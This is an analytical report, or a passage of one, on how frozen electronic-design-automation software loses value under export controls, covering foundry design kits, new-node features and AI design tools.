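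Newcomers would probably suffer most from losing this help. Foster reported in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that first-time success fell especially sharply among car makers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. These companies can generally buy current tools and support, so their difficulties suggest that vendors' engineers only partly make up for a lack of experience. By the same reasoning, HiSilicon, which has designed chips for many years, should need less help than a Chinese start-up working on its first accelerator.

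Public figures give only a rough idea of how many people do this work. Cadence had about 13,800 employees at the end of 2025, a substantial majority of them in engineering, but that includes the developers who write the software. The vendors have support staff in China, and a cut-off can affect them directly. Cadence warns that trade rules may stop some staff who are not "US persons" from doing their jobs without authorisation if the work involves controlled technology. An application engineer in Shanghai could know how to solve a customer's problem but be unable to help while employed by the vendor. Some of these engineers may then move to Chinese companies, and AI agents may be able to do part of the support work.

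### Evidence from the vendors' accounts

When vendors prepare their accounts, they have to judge how closely their software depends on updates. Under US accounting rules, a company that sells a licence together with updates and support must decide whether these are separate products or a single one. If the licence is separate, the company generally records its price as revenue when it delivers the software; otherwise, it spreads the combined revenue over the length of the contract.

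Cadence has concluded that the licences, updates and technical support in its time-based software contracts form "a single, combined performance obligation". This supports the claim that updates matter, because Cadence is telling its investors and auditors that a licence without them is not a separate product. Synopsys's statement that its software needs frequent updates to stay useful also supports this claim.

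By contrast, Cadence treats most of its licences for circuit blocks and for certain software as separate from their updates and support. This is plausible for the blocks, because Cadence generally licenses them for specific designs. A team with a working memory controller can build it into its chip without waiting for another version.

But none of this shows how quickly a frozen install loses its value. The accounting question has only two answers, and Cadence gives the same one for a type of contract whether the customer designs simple chips at 28nm or accelerators at 3nm. Cadence says it spreads the revenue evenly over time because of its own "generally consistent efforts", so the even spread doesn't show when customers need the results of those efforts.

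Changes in the totals are no better as a measure of how much chip designers depend on updates. For the quarter ending 31 January 2026, Synopsys (2026) reported $951.5 million in revenue from time-based products and $741.5 million from products whose revenue it records upfront. The upfront share of the two had risen from 31% to 44% in a year, but much of that change probably came from Synopsys's purchase of Ansys during the year, not from chip designers becoming less dependent on updates.

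Market prices for the same software with and without updates would be more informative, but Cadence rarely sells its products separately, so there is little to compare. The best substitute may be the old maintenance fee of 15–20% of the licence price per year. If that fee matched the value of the updates, a tool without them would have lost about a sixth of its value in the first year. But vendors set the fee, and it reflected the average customer, who may not have been working on the newest node.

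### Stable versions and new nodes

An advantage of an old version is that its users know its faults. After several tape-outs, a company's tool team has a list of settings that cause crashes and scripts that avoid them. Some customers stay on an early release even when they could update, as Marben has with Virtuoso. Many teams also avoid changing versions mid-project, since an update can alter results they have already checked. For the rest of such a project, a frozen install may behave much like a supported one.

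Large companies have other ways to protect themselves. Wong and colleagues report that most of them license at least two of the three main simulators so they can compare results. A designer with two timing tools can do the same, and will then miss a false pass only if both tools make the same mistake. Some electronics manufacturers also have their own EDA software, and Cadence counts them among its competitors.

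A company can also search for bugs deliberately. Cosgrove and colleagues released their test program as open-source software, and at the speed they report, the whole campaign would take about 120 days on a single processor thread, or ten days on twelve. Someone would have to adapt the method to tools for chips other than FPGAs. It also detects only changes to the logic, so it would miss a mistake in the placement or wiring. Customers can't repair the bugs they find because they don't have the source code, so they can only avoid the functions that contain them.

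All of these defences work best when the next project resembles the last. Researchers found the two Vivado bugs, which were in a mature product, by giving it unusual circuits. A designer who uses a stable tool for a much larger accelerator, or for a new way of stacking dies, may also run code that few people have tested. The age of the software then matters less than how much the design has changed since the cut-off.

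The loss is probably greatest at the start of a new node. The parts of the tool that handle the node are new, few customers have used them in a real project, and the foundry is still revising its files. Application engineers fill many of the gaps. A post about start-ups on Cadence's blog asserts that the first release of a product "never works properly" and that application engineers have to make up for its deficiencies with their expertise. The big three vendors test their software far more thoroughly than a start-up can, but their first customers on a new node also depend on engineers who can answer questions the manuals don't cover yet.

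The effect of a cut-off therefore depends heavily on its date. If Cadence fixes a version for about two years, a designer who loses access just after the base release misses nearly all of those fixes, while one who loses access at the end of the two years misses almost none. The first designer could go back to the previous version, which has had its full two years of fixes, but only if that version supports the node. It probably does if the node is mature, but if the node is new, the designer may have to either use the newer version without its later fixes or give up designing for that node.

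Even a stable version of design software needs a computer that can run it. Synopsys' *SUSE Linux and Windows OS Support Changes for Y-Foundation Releases* lists several operating systems that the company's 2026 versions no longer support, including Windows 10 and SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 12. Users stuck on an old version instead have to keep old operating systems running after security fixes end. Virtual machines make this manageable for years, so it inconveniences these users more than it limits them.

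For a Chinese accelerator team, losing bug fixes and help from vendor engineers would therefore matter much less on SMIC's N+2 process than on N+3. A team that has designed two chips for N+2 with the same tools has seen most of the bugs that a third, similar chip is likely to trigger. On N+3, it would run into new bugs in software that no longer gets fixes, without vendor engineers to help.

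## How software releases are matched to foundry processes

Foundries and EDA vendors jointly develop the process files for each new process and the software that reads them, over several years. A designer who is cut off from updates keeps the installed software but gets none of the later results of this work. How much that matters depends on how far development of the process had progressed by then.

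### From a draft process to a tape-out

When a foundry develops a new process, it starts with the rule decks of the previous one, since most of the old rules still apply. It chooses one checking tool, runs trial layouts through it and adjusts the rules until the engineers in charge of the process accept the results. According to Electronic Design's *What Does Design Rule Signoff Really Mean* (2011), the resulting deck, run on that tool, defines what the foundry accepts at sign-off. The foundry certifies other checkers only after their results match.

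That first tool is usually Calibre. Ferguson says in *The IC designers complete guide to design rule checking* that foundries worldwide write their official decks in SVRF, Calibre's own rule language. Ferguson works for Siemens, and the 2011 article's author marketed Calibre, so both had reason to stress its position. But the leading foundries do ask for a layout that passes Calibre, which fits both accounts.

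The foundry shares early versions of its PDK with vendors and customers long before the process is ready for production. Version numbers such as 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 show how mature the process is. In Design & Reuse's *What Is the Intel 14A PDK 0.9, and Why Does It Matter*, Ali Farhang, who oversees Intel's PDKs, called the release cycle "the clock that orchestrates technology development". Intel's researchers, the EDA vendors and the customers plan their work around it. Farhang's colleague Ben Sell said that many customers wait for version 0.9 before starting a design. Version 1.0 signals that the process is on track for high-volume manufacturing.

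Vendors use the early kits to add support for the process to their tools, and the foundry then tests the updated tools. TSMC runs a certification programme with Cadence, Siemens EDA and Synopsys as its major partners. For its newest process, the programme has 13 categories, including placement and routing, timing, layout checks and circuit simulation, but not logic synthesis. When Cadence listed its tools for TSMC's N2 and A16 processes in April 2026, it described the placement and routing tool Innovus as certified but the synthesis tool Genus only as "enabled". An old synthesis tool may therefore be easier to use with a new process than an old layout checker.

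The 2011 article describes revisions to the design rules and the deck's code throughout the life of a node, even after certification. A team that starts on version 0.9 of the kit has to move to each later version and repeat its checks until the foundry accepts the finished layout. Each move may require a newer version of a tool, which a customer with vendor support can download.

### The example of TSMC's A14

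TSMC's A14, a 1.4nm-class process, shows how long it takes to match software to a new process. In April 2025, Synopsys announced that it had begun developing design flows for A14, when its flows for the earlier A16 and N2P processes were already certified (Synopsys, 2025). In September, it expected the first A14 kit towards the end of the year (Synopsys, 2025). By April 2026, it was extending its power analysis and electromagnetic extraction tools from A16 to A14 (Synopsys, 2026).

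黃 (2026), in *台積電1.4奈米開放設計 2028量產*, reported the certification status for version 0.9 of the A14 kit on 1 October 2026. Synopsys had passed in all 13 categories, Cadence in 12 and Siemens in 5. Siemens's five categories probably cover layout checks, extraction of wire properties and circuit simulation, because in July Siemens listed its placement and routing tool and its power analysis tool for A14 as work in progress. TSMC had also validated one complete flow each from Synopsys and Cadence, both on an Arm Cortex-A725 processor core.

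At a workshop in Munich on 24 November, a TSMC speaker said that version 0.9 of the A14 design kit and the tools around it were "ready for design in", according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC opens its 1.4nm A14 node to chip designs*. TSMC plans trial production for the second half of 2027 and volume production for the second half of 2028. Work on the design flows began about a year and a half before customers could start real designs, and more than three years before volume production. A designer who lost updates on the day of the workshop would have certified tools for version 0.9, but would have to use those same tools for every later revision of the kit.

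Chinese designers already need a licence for A14 tools because the process uses GAAFETs. TSMC and the vendors also matched tools to FinFET processes in much the same way. Cadence (2016) announced that its tools were certified for TSMC's latest 7nm rules and transistor models by September 2016, several years before the US restricted Huawei.

A new process name doesn't always mean new software. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* reports that N2P can use circuit blocks made for N2, and that A16 is N2P with the power supply moved to the back of the chip. A14 is a completely new node and needs new blocks and new EDA software. 黃 reported that A14 customers will be able to move to its successor, A13, without changing their design flow and get a chip about 6% smaller.

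Even a variant of an existing node can require further certification. In July 2026, Siemens's power analysis software was certified at 3nm and 2nm, but the company was still working on the digital version of the tool for the latest variants. I-Connect007's *Siemens, TSMC Extend Collaboration to Drive Semiconductor Design Innovation* reported certification of a Siemens extraction tool for the "newest version" of N2P. An old tool could plausibly remain usable through several of these smaller steps, but a new node is much more likely to make it obsolete.

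TSMC has previewed a kit that gives AI agents its expertise in implementing chips, according to *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (Shilov, 2026). *TSMC Unveils an AI Design Kit That Lets AI Agents Design Chips* (Faisal, 2026) says the kit sits on top of the ordinary PDK, works with agents such as Cadence's InnoStack, and promises to cut design cycles from 18 months to 12. That figure is unproven, but if it is roughly right, a team without the vendors' current agents would be much slower than its competitors, even if its old tools could still read the ordinary PDK.

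### What fails when the kit moves on

The simplest failure is that the old program can't read a file in the kit. Kit files are partly written in the tools' own languages, and vendors add commands to those languages over time. An old program typically stops with an error when it reaches a command it doesn't recognize. A kit contains separate files for different tools because each tool expects its data in its own format, as riosmpw's *OpenRPDK28* notes for an open 28nm kit. The layout checker may therefore reject its file while the simulator loads its own.

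Newer programs usually work with older files. Andrew Beckett, answering a customer on Cadence's forum, said he would be surprised if a technology file made for an older version no longer worked in a newer one. But Curt, in *what versions of python and python packages are needed*, described errors from two open kits after installing a recent version of the layout program KLayout. A designer who keeps both the tool and the kit unchanged avoids these mismatches, as long as the foundry still accepts the old kit.

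A new rule is harder to handle when it requires a calculation that the old checker can't perform. Silicon Semiconductor reported that Cadence had to add support for voltage-dependent rules on power rails and for "asymmetric coloring" for TSMC's 5nm process. Colouring means assigning neighbouring shapes to different masks when they are too close together to print in one exposure. Under a voltage-dependent rule, the required spacing between two wires depends on the voltages they carry, so a checker that only measures shapes can't determine whether a layout passes. Engineers could get around this by requiring the largest spacing everywhere, but the chip would then be larger than necessary.

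Circuit simulators can also become outdated. A simulator calculates the current through a transistor from a set of equations, and the kit supplies the numbers that go into them. The standard equations for FinFETs, known as BSIM-CMG, come in numbered versions, and a kit written for a later version may contain parameters that an older simulator doesn't recognise. Some kits supply the equations themselves in Verilog-A, a language that an older simulator may be able to run, but someone still has to show that the results are accurate enough. Siemens (2025) said that certification of its Analog FastSPICE simulator for N2P and A16 followed months of intensive work with TSMC.

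A simulator that no longer matches the process has a limited effect on an accelerator team, because most of an accelerator consists of standard cells, whose timing and power figures come with the process. Engineers simulate individual transistors mainly when they design memories and high-speed connections, which many companies license as finished blocks. A team that has also lost access to those blocks may have to design them itself with the mismatched simulator.

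The foundry may also refuse results from an old tool, even if it ran without error. Richardson and Aarne report in ChinaTalk that a foundry generally supports only the latest version of its kit, so a designer who kept an older kit would have no official basis for claiming that the layout is correct. This obstacle is easier to waive than missing software functions, because the foundry sets the policy and can accept the design anyway after running the layout checks on its own copy of the tool.

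### A rule file that requires a newer checker

Foundries keep their commercial rule decks confidential, so the clearest public example comes from the open-source kit for the American foundry SkyWater's 130nm process. Tim Edwards writes the rule file that lets the free layout tool Magic check designs for that process. The first public version (Edwards, 2020) includes a comment that it is for Magic 8.3.24 or newer.

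A later revision added a "requires" line that, according to the change note in the foss-eda-tools repository, forces users to update Magic to version 8.3.99. The same revision uses the mask-hints operator, which Magic gained in version 8.3.98. This operator lets designers add their own shapes to mask layers that Magic otherwise generates automatically. A still later file, also by Edwards (2020), requires version 8.3.260.

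A log in the foss-eda-tools code collection records a copy of Magic at revision 93, compiled on 17 December 2020. If the copy's owner had stopped updating it then, the three files would have affected it as follows.

| Rule file | Magic version required | A copy frozen at 8.3.93 |
|---|---|---|
| First public release | 8.3.24 | New enough |
| Revision with the "requires" line | 8.3.99 | 6 revisions too old |
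| Later revision | 8.3.260 | 167 revisions too old |

The file is plain text, so the owner could delete the "requires" line. Magic would then reach the mask-hints instruction, which revision 93 doesn't support. Deleting that too might make the file load, but the tool would ignore any shapes a designer had added with mask hints, and the masks could come out wrong. The owner would have to find every such case and draw the shapes by hand, which is tedious but possible for a small chip.

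The example probably exaggerates how fast commercial tools go out of date. Magic is free and anyone can update it in minutes, so Edwards had little reason to keep the file compatible with old versions. A commercial foundry has customers in the middle of expensive projects who don't want to change their software, and it may avoid new commands for their sake. But an advanced process changes far more than a 130nm one, so its foundry may have less choice about using new commands.

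### How often kits change

Richardson and Aarne estimate that foundries update their kits about once a month on average, though some do so every few weeks and others only about every three months. They base this estimate on claims by four Chinese writers and quote no foundry release notes, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess.

How often a kit is updated depends on what counts as an update. The change log for SkyWater's rule file, mostly by Edwards, lists about 44 changes in roughly three months, or one every two days. Many were small, such as a correction to the height of the layers or an extra type of protective device. Numbered milestones are much further apart. Intel's customers already had version 0.5 of the 14A kit by May 2026, and the company planned to release version 0.9 in October, according to Joo (2026), in *Intel Accelerates 1.4nm Foundry Push, Targets Mass Production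 in 2029*. TSMC took about a year to get from the first A14 kit to version 0.9, if the first kit came out on schedule. Minor revisions between these milestones could plausibly come monthly.

How long a frozen install lasts depends mainly on what share of kit revisions require newer software. A revision that only corrects a layer height doesn't, because an old program can read the new value as easily as the original. If a kit changes every month and one revision in 12 requires newer software, the install will last about a year on average. If one in 50 does, it will last more than four years. With a revision every three months, both periods would be three times as long. These shares are illustrations, since foundries don't publish how often a revision raises the minimum version.

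The vendors' release schedules make the higher shares less likely, because a kit can't use a function that no released tool has. Synopsys's feature releases and Cadence's incremental releases of Virtuoso both come out less often than kit updates, which Richardson and Aarne estimate are monthly on average. Vendors give foundries preview versions, but ordinary customers would have to wait for the general release. So most monthly kit updates probably work with software that is at least several months old.

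The Chinese writers whom Richardson and Aarne quote are right that foundries and vendors coordinate their work. They overstate the case if they mean that a designer who misses one update cannot continue. Their argument is strongest when a node is new. Siemens's table of certified tools still includes processes at 0.18 micrometres and above. The rules for these processes have had decades to settle, so a designer using one might not notice for years that updates had stopped.

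### Whether kits check software licences

The same writers claim that kits verify the customer's software licence and that each update repeats the check, so a foundry would notice a pirated copy. Richardson and Aarne repeat this claim and describe the kit as part of the EDA software, although foundries supply it separately.

Farhang's account of Intel's kits and the contents list of the open 28nm kit don't support the claim. Both describe design data, such as device models and layout rules. The software vendors handle licence checks, as when Cadence withheld its licence keys from Huawei and SMIC.

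A foundry can find out which software version a customer used without any hidden mechanism. Checking tools usually print their version number in the report that accompanies a layout, and the foundry can ask for that report. The report would show an outdated version whether or not the customer had paid for the software. A licence check would make little difference for a lawful copy that no longer receives updates, since its licence is valid until it expires.

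### SMIC's kits and rule decks

SMIC's customers depend on its design kits just as TSMC's customers depend on TSMC's, but SMIC and many of its customers have lost access to the same software vendors. SMIC used to work openly with these vendors, and its design services group developed a reference flow for its 28nm process jointly with Cadence. By March 2020, SMIC was promoting a process called N+1 as comparable in some respects to rivals' 7nm processes, although its most advanced line in production was at 14nm (Gu, 2020, *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*). The US put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, and American vendors then needed a licence to send it software or help it with a new kit.

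It is unclear who wrote the kits and rule decks for N+2 and N+3 and which tools they support. SMIC is the most likely author, because foundries normally write their own decks and the vendors could no longer help freely. If SMIC followed the usual practice, it wrote the layout rules in Calibre's language, which its engineers and customers already knew. It may also have written versions for Chinese tools. These are inferences from industry practice, and SMIC could have made other arrangements, for example with its largest customers.

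The kits evidently work, since Huawei's 7nm phone processors show that at least one designer took a chip through to production, though not which versions of the tools it used. According to eeNews Europe, TechInsights concluded that SMIC might lack some of the circuit libraries that Synopsys and Cadence usually provide, but that basic cells were available from other suppliers and SMIC could still support a complete 7nm process. TechInsights expected a greater effect on the range of chips SMIC could make, because Arm's process-specific packages for its processors might also be unavailable.

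SMIC's customers may be able to keep using old software because SMIC's own software may be old too. If SMIC has had no new version of Calibre since December 2020, it can't test a rule deck that needs a later one, so any customer with a copy of the same age can read every deck SMIC produces. HiSilicon lost access in May 2019, so its last lawful copy would be at most 19 months older than SMIC's. That gap is fairly small for 7nm work, because vendors had added most of the functions for 7nm rules years before. But SMIC may have obtained newer software, under a licence or otherwise, and a customer with an older copy could then have the same problem as at TSMC.

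SMIC can also choose to support old versions. It could avoid commands that its customers' tools lack, or maintain two decks for the same process. Where an old checker can't express a new rule, SMIC could give customers a simpler, stricter one and check the exact rule itself when the layout arrives. This would take more engineers and more testing, and the stricter rules would make some chips larger. A foundry with a few large customers can do this work more easily than one with hundreds, because it can ask each one which versions it has.

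TSMC has no comparable reason to support old tools. Almost all of its customers can download the current ones, and the extra work would benefit a few designers whose advanced chips TSMC may be unable to make under US rules. TSMC also uses new software functions to get more out of each process. In an article on TSMC's 5nm process, SemiWiki described how vendors build a foundry's requirements into their tools early in a node's development. Delaying new functions to accommodate old installs would hurt the customers who pay for the newest process.

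If SMIC makes its newest process, N+3, without EUV lithography, as it does its 7nm chips, a checker from 2019 or 2020 might not be able to handle the colouring rules for the densest layers. A current version might not be much better. Vendors developed their 5nm functions with foundries that had EUV machines, and they can't freely work with SMIC on the rules it needs instead. A Chinese designer who lawfully receives every update would still be using tools that nobody had certified for N+3 with the vendor's help. The designer's advantage over a rival whose software no longer gets updates is therefore probably smaller on N+3 than at TSMC.

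## Features that new nodes and AI accelerators require

Most new nodes require design software to perform new kinds of calculation, and large AI accelerators add further requirements at any node. A copy of the software that no longer receives updates lacks whichever of these calculations the vendor had not added by the cut-off date.

### Splitting a layer over several masks

The tightest wires on a 20nm process repeat every 64nm, which is too fine for a lithography machine with 193nm light to print in one exposure. Foundries therefore split each of the densest layers across two masks and expose the wafer twice, a method called double patterning. *The physical design challenges of 20nm processes* (Gao, 2012) explains how this affects the router, the tool that draws the wires. Gao designed Synopsys's router and had a product to sell, but every vendor's router has to deal with the same geometry.

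The tool must assign each shape on the layer to one of two masks so that no two shapes on the same mask are too close together. This is impossible wherever an odd number of shapes form a ring in which each shape is too close to the next to share a mask. If three wires are each too close to the other two, for example, two of them have to end up on the same mask. Most layout rules concern only neighbouring shapes, but one of these rings can stretch across the whole chip, so the router has to avoid creating it. A router without this function could space the wires further apart, but the chip would then lose the density that was the reason for moving to 20nm.

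A third mask solves the three-wire case but makes the general problem much harder. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2014), in *Layout Decomposition for Triple Patterning Lithography*, showed that this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that quickly finds the best split for every layout. Their approximate method ran up to 140 times faster than their improved exact one on very dense layouts, but across their tests it left 9% more conflicts, places where two shapes on the same mask are too close and someone has to change the layout. *Layout Decomposition for Quadruple Patterning Lithography and Beyond* (2014) extends the problem to four or more masks.

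Extra masks also complicate timing analysis. *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) lists alignment as one of the main drawbacks of multiple patterning, because the second exposure never lands exactly where it should. The gap between neighbouring wires therefore varies from chip to chip, and so does their electrical influence on each other. Extraction tools, which calculate the wires' resistance and capacitance, now have to produce a range of values instead of a single one. Electronic Specifier listed this function among Cadence's additions for 20nm.

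Commercial support for double patterning arrived in October 2012, when TSMC (2012) announced a 20nm design flow with qualified tools for placement and routing and for timing and layout checks. Synopsys (2012) named five of its products in that flow. Routing at 7nm needed further functions, which also predate the Huawei ban by years. Synopsys told investors in early 2016 that every 10nm and 7nm tape-out so far had used its tools, as quoted by Kundojjala and colleagues.

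TSMC's first 7nm process used no EUV lithography, and neither does SMIC's. A 2019 copy of the design software therefore contains the kinds of calculation that SMIC's N+2 is likely to need, but it may lack some that N+3 needs.

### Fins and variation

The current in a FinFET flows through upright fins, and each transistor has a whole number of them, so a designer who needs slightly more current than two fins can carry has to use three. The placement tool must keep every cell on a fixed grid of fins, the layout checker must apply rules for the fins' edges, and the extraction tool must model the three-dimensional structures around each transistor. Synopsys (2013) announced in May that TSMC had certified its tools for the 16nm FinFET process, and later that year it described the additions to each tool.

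Small transistors also vary more. Two gates with identical drawings switch at slightly different speeds, and the timing tool has to allow for slow gates without treating every gate as slow at once. Suppose a path has 16 gates, each with an average delay of 10 picoseconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 picoseconds. If the tool treats every gate as three standard deviations slow, the path takes 16 × 11.5 = 184 picoseconds. But if the variations are independent, the standard deviation of the whole path is only √16 × 0.5 = 2 picoseconds, and a path three standard deviations slow takes 160 + 3 × 2 = 166 picoseconds. The calculated speed of this hypothetical circuit is then about 11% higher, with no change to the layout. The real gain is smaller because some variation affects the whole chip together.

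Better data lets the tool cut this margin safely. An older method assumed that copies of a cell vary equally regardless of the input signal or the load the cell drives. Cadence's *Addressing Process Variation and Reducing Timing Pessimism at 16nm and Below* warns that this assumption can make the analysis far too optimistic or too pessimistic. Synopsys (2014) reported that the industry agreed in September 2014 on a common format, the Liberty Variation Format, which records the variation for each combination of input and load. An extension followed in February 2017 for very low supply voltages, where the distribution of delays is lopsided and a single standard deviation describes it badly. Synopsys (2017) said its tools supported the extension immediately.

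### Gate-all-around transistors and power from the back

In a GAAFET, the gate surrounds thin horizontal sheets of silicon. The simulator needs equations and parameters for this structure, the extraction tool has to model new three-dimensional shapes, and the layout checker needs rules for the sheets. The routing tool needs less change because it works with finished cells and tables of their delays. An old router might therefore produce a plausible 2nm layout, but the old sign-off tools couldn't confirm that it works.

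Samsung began making 3nm chips with GAAFETs in mid-2022, so some designers must have had suitable software by then. Support for TSMC's first GAAFET process, N2, came later. Kundojjala and colleagues say that foundries start developing design kits with the vendors about 24 months before production, and for A14 the lead time is more than three years. TSMC started volume production of N2 in late 2025, so the joint work would have begun in 2022 or 2023. A copy of the software last updated in 2022 would contain early N2 functions at best. In early 2025, Synopsys told investors that an American cloud company had taped out a 2nm test chip entirely with its software.

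Power wiring on the back of the wafer is newer still. On ordinary chips, signal and power wires share the metal layers above the transistors. A16 moves the power wires below the transistors, which frees space for signals and shortens the current's path. The design software must plan two networks, place the vertical connections between them, and calculate the electrical effects on both sides. It also needs a new heat model, because the transistors now sit between two stacks of metal instead of on a thick layer of silicon that spreads their heat.

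Synopsys (2025) announced that by September 2025 TSMC had certified its power and heat analysis tools, which it acquired with Ansys, for both N2P and A16. An installation last updated in 2022 would have no support for A16.

### Current and heat in a large accelerator

In round numbers, a data-centre processor that consumes 700 watts at 0.7 volts draws 1,000 amperes. If the designers allow the voltage to sag by 5% on the way to the transistors, the power network can have a total resistance of at most 35 millionths of an ohm, and even at that limit it turns 35 watts into heat. A power network that suits a phone chip can therefore fail in an accelerator.

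The analysis tool finds the weak spots by solving a very large system of linear equations, *Gv = i*, where *G* describes how well each piece of the network conducts, *i* is the current each part of the circuit draws, and *v* is the unknown voltage at every point. The tool has to repeat this for many patterns of activity, because a grid that handles the average load may still fail when thousands of arithmetic units start at the same clock tick. Hot transistors also leak more current, which makes them hotter, so the power and temperature calculations have to alternate until their results agree.

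Vendors have long sold the separate parts of this analysis, and the newest products combine them. In 2026 Synopsys introduced Multiphysics Fusion, which integrates Ansys's analysis with its own design tools, according to Electronics Media's *Synopsys Outlines Vision for Engineering the Future* (2026). By July, Synopsys (2026) was demonstrating it for power, heat and signal quality in chips with several dies. A team with an older installation can still run the programs one after another and pass the files between them. This takes longer, and a team that can't run enough rounds will probably add a safety margin, which means a slower clock, a thicker power grid or a higher supply voltage.

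Larger chips are also harder to verify. AMD built emulation models of up to 20 billion gates for the MI455X, according to Synopsys (2026). Cadence's Palladium Z3 emulator, released in 2024, can hold 48 billion. Emulators are hardware, depreciated over five to seven years, so an owner who loses vendor support keeps the existing capacity but can't add to it and may have no one to repair it. Because accelerators repeat the same processing core many times, a team with limited capacity can emulate one die or a few cores in full detail and replace the rest with simplified models, but it risks missing errors that appear only when everything runs together.

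### Stacked dies and the blocks that connect them

A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, so the makers of the largest accelerators combine several dies in a package. One way is to put them side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of wiring that also connects them to stacks of memory. The design software has to route the wires between the dies, calculate how those wires affect fast signals, model how heat moves through the package, and arrange thousands of tiny contacts so that the dies line up.

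TSMC's October 2012 announcement included a flow for this method, which it calls CoWoS. The flow covered all of these tasks and, according to TSMC, needed only "minimal changes in existing methodologies". A customer whose software stopped updating in 2019 therefore had seven years to adopt it. Dies stacked on top of one another are harder to design, because each one heats its neighbours and draws its power through them.

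AMD used a newer product, Synopsys's 3DIC Compiler, for the MI455X. It handles package layout, routing between dies and final checks in one system. Synopsys says it shortened the schedule and reduced manual work, but gives no figures. Engineers previously did such work by hand or with scripts, so an older install slows the design of a multi-die accelerator but doesn't prevent it.

The circuits at the edge of each die are a bigger obstacle. An accelerator needs an interface for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), links to the other dies, and connections to other chips in the data centre. Each has a digital controller, which designers can move to a new process fairly easily, and an analogue part that sends and receives the signals. The analogue part depends on the exact behaviour of the transistors, so designers must redesign it for every node and usually test it in silicon. For example, an HBM interface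 designed for TSMC's 7nm process won't work on SMIC's 7nm process.

The suppliers are often the companies that sell the software. Cadence lists blocks for HBM, PCI Express and UALink, a link between accelerators, in its 2025 annual report. That year it bought Arm's Artisan business, which supplies cell libraries and memory generators for advanced nodes at leading foundries. AMD used Synopsys's memory interface technology for the MI455X. According to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Synopsys and Samsung Foundry Deepen Collaboration* (2026), Synopsys announced AI-powered design tools and certified interface blocks for Samsung's advanced nodes together at one event.

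A supplier can lose a project because it lacks a block, even without export restrictions. Synopsys didn't have blocks ready for Intel's 18A process when customers started choosing suppliers, and Kundojjala and colleagues report that early contracts went to Cadence instead. Intel had been Synopsys's largest customer for two decades. If even Synopsys fell behind, a Chinese designer would need a long time to develop the same blocks for SMIC on its own.

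Old interface blocks also limit performance directly, and work in the routing tool cannot make up for this. The HBM2 standard, as of 2019, allowed about 0.3 terabytes per second to and from each memory stack, while the 2025 HBM4 standard allows about 2. An accelerator with the older interface would need nearly seven stacks to match the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack.

### AI functions inside the tools

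The oldest AI functions search for good settings. A placement and routing tool has hundreds of options, and products such as Cadence's Cerebrus and Synopsys's DSO.ai run the tool many times with different combinations and learn from the results. Cadence counted 180 tape-outs with Cerebrus by early 2023 and more than 1,000 by early 2025. MediaTek used Cerebrus to reduce a die's area by 5% and its power by more than 6%, and Samsung's Indian design centre reported an 8–11% improvement in combined performance, power and area. Kundojjala and colleagues relay these results, but Cadence chose which customers to name, so typical gains are probably lower.

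Prices give a rough second measure. Synopsys told investors in 2024 that customers pay about 20% more when they renew a contract with AI-enhanced tools. If customers were free to refuse the increase, their paying it would suggest that the AI functions are worth at least that much to them. But the vendors retain more than 95% of their customers every year, so customers may be paying some of the increase because they lack alternatives.

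Assistants based on language models came next, and Synopsys was expanding its Copilot by September 2025 (Synopsys, 2025). In 2026 the vendors moved on to agents, which run the tools themselves. On 10 February, Cadence launched its ChipStack AI Super Agent to help engineers design, debug, verify and sign off chips (Bloomberg, *Cadence Touts AI as Way to Speed Design, Cope With Labor Crunch*, 2026). In July, Synopsys presented a verification system, built with Nvidia, in which one agent breaks the goal into tasks and passes them to specialised agents (Synopsys, 2026). By then all three big vendors were shipping such products, according to Futurum's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*.

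The published gains are large, but the figures come mostly from the sellers. Synopsys reports "up to 50x" faster validation for the Synopsys and Nvidia system. Synopsys (2026) also reports that when AMD used its AI tools, productivity roughly doubled, the time to sign-off halved and design costs fell by a factor of five. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because doubling each engineer's output would halve the labour cost, and it isn't clear where the rest of a fivefold saving would come from.

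Verification takes about 65% of design time, so even if agents only halved it, an 18-month project would finish almost six months earlier, assuming the stages run one after another. Simulators and formal tools, which otherwise age slowly, would then become outdated sooner. A simulator from 2022 still gives the same answers, but its owner may take half a year longer to get them than a competitor with agents, unless independent agents can run the old software just as well.

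On 30 September 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI agreed to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to operate Synopsys's tools as an expert engineer would. *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, published by Design & Reuse, reports no measured gains; the first trials with chip companies were under way. The companies' plan for selling the model matters more for export controls. OpenAI will host it, and customers will buy it together with the computing power and the software licences. Because nothing stays on the customer's premises, a ban would end access to a service like this on the first day, and customers would have no copy to keep using without updates.

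Ravi Subramanian, Synopsys's chief product management officer, told Nikkei Asia that the company had begun exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to build similar tools for the Chinese market, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). He also said that customers now need to complete a chip design in less than a year. If such a product is released and the Chinese partner hosts the model, a later ban might remove the underlying Synopsys tools but leave the model in China, along with whatever it had learned about using them.

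### What installs from 2019, 2022 and 2025 contain

The table assumes a customer who had every current product from the main vendors at the end of the year shown. "Present" means designers could use the function for real projects. The "absent" entries for GAAFETs and backside power are inferences from the foundries' schedules. Because of the 2022 control, a lawful copy in China may lack GAAFET tools even where the table marks them as present.

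| Feature | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Evidence for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double patterning | Present | Present | Present | TSMC, 2012 |
| Routing for 7nm multi-patterning | Present | Present | Present | 7nm tape-outs by early 2016 (Kundojjala and colleagues) |
| FinFET rules and models | Present | Present | Present | Synopsys, 2013 |
| Common format for timing variation | Present | Present | Present | Synopsys, 2014; low-voltage extension, Synopsys, 2017 |
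| GAAFET design | Absent | Partial | Present | Samsung's 3nm production, 2022; N2P certification, Synopsys, 2025 |
| Backside power | Absent | Absent | Present | A16 certification, Synopsys, 2025 |
| Dies on an interposer | Present | Present | Present | TSMC, 2012 |
| Power and heat analysis joined to the design tools | Partial | Partial | Partial | Multiphysics Fusion, 2026 (Electronics Media) |
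| HBM4 interface blocks | Absent | Absent | Present | Cadence's 2025 range (Kundojjala and colleagues) |
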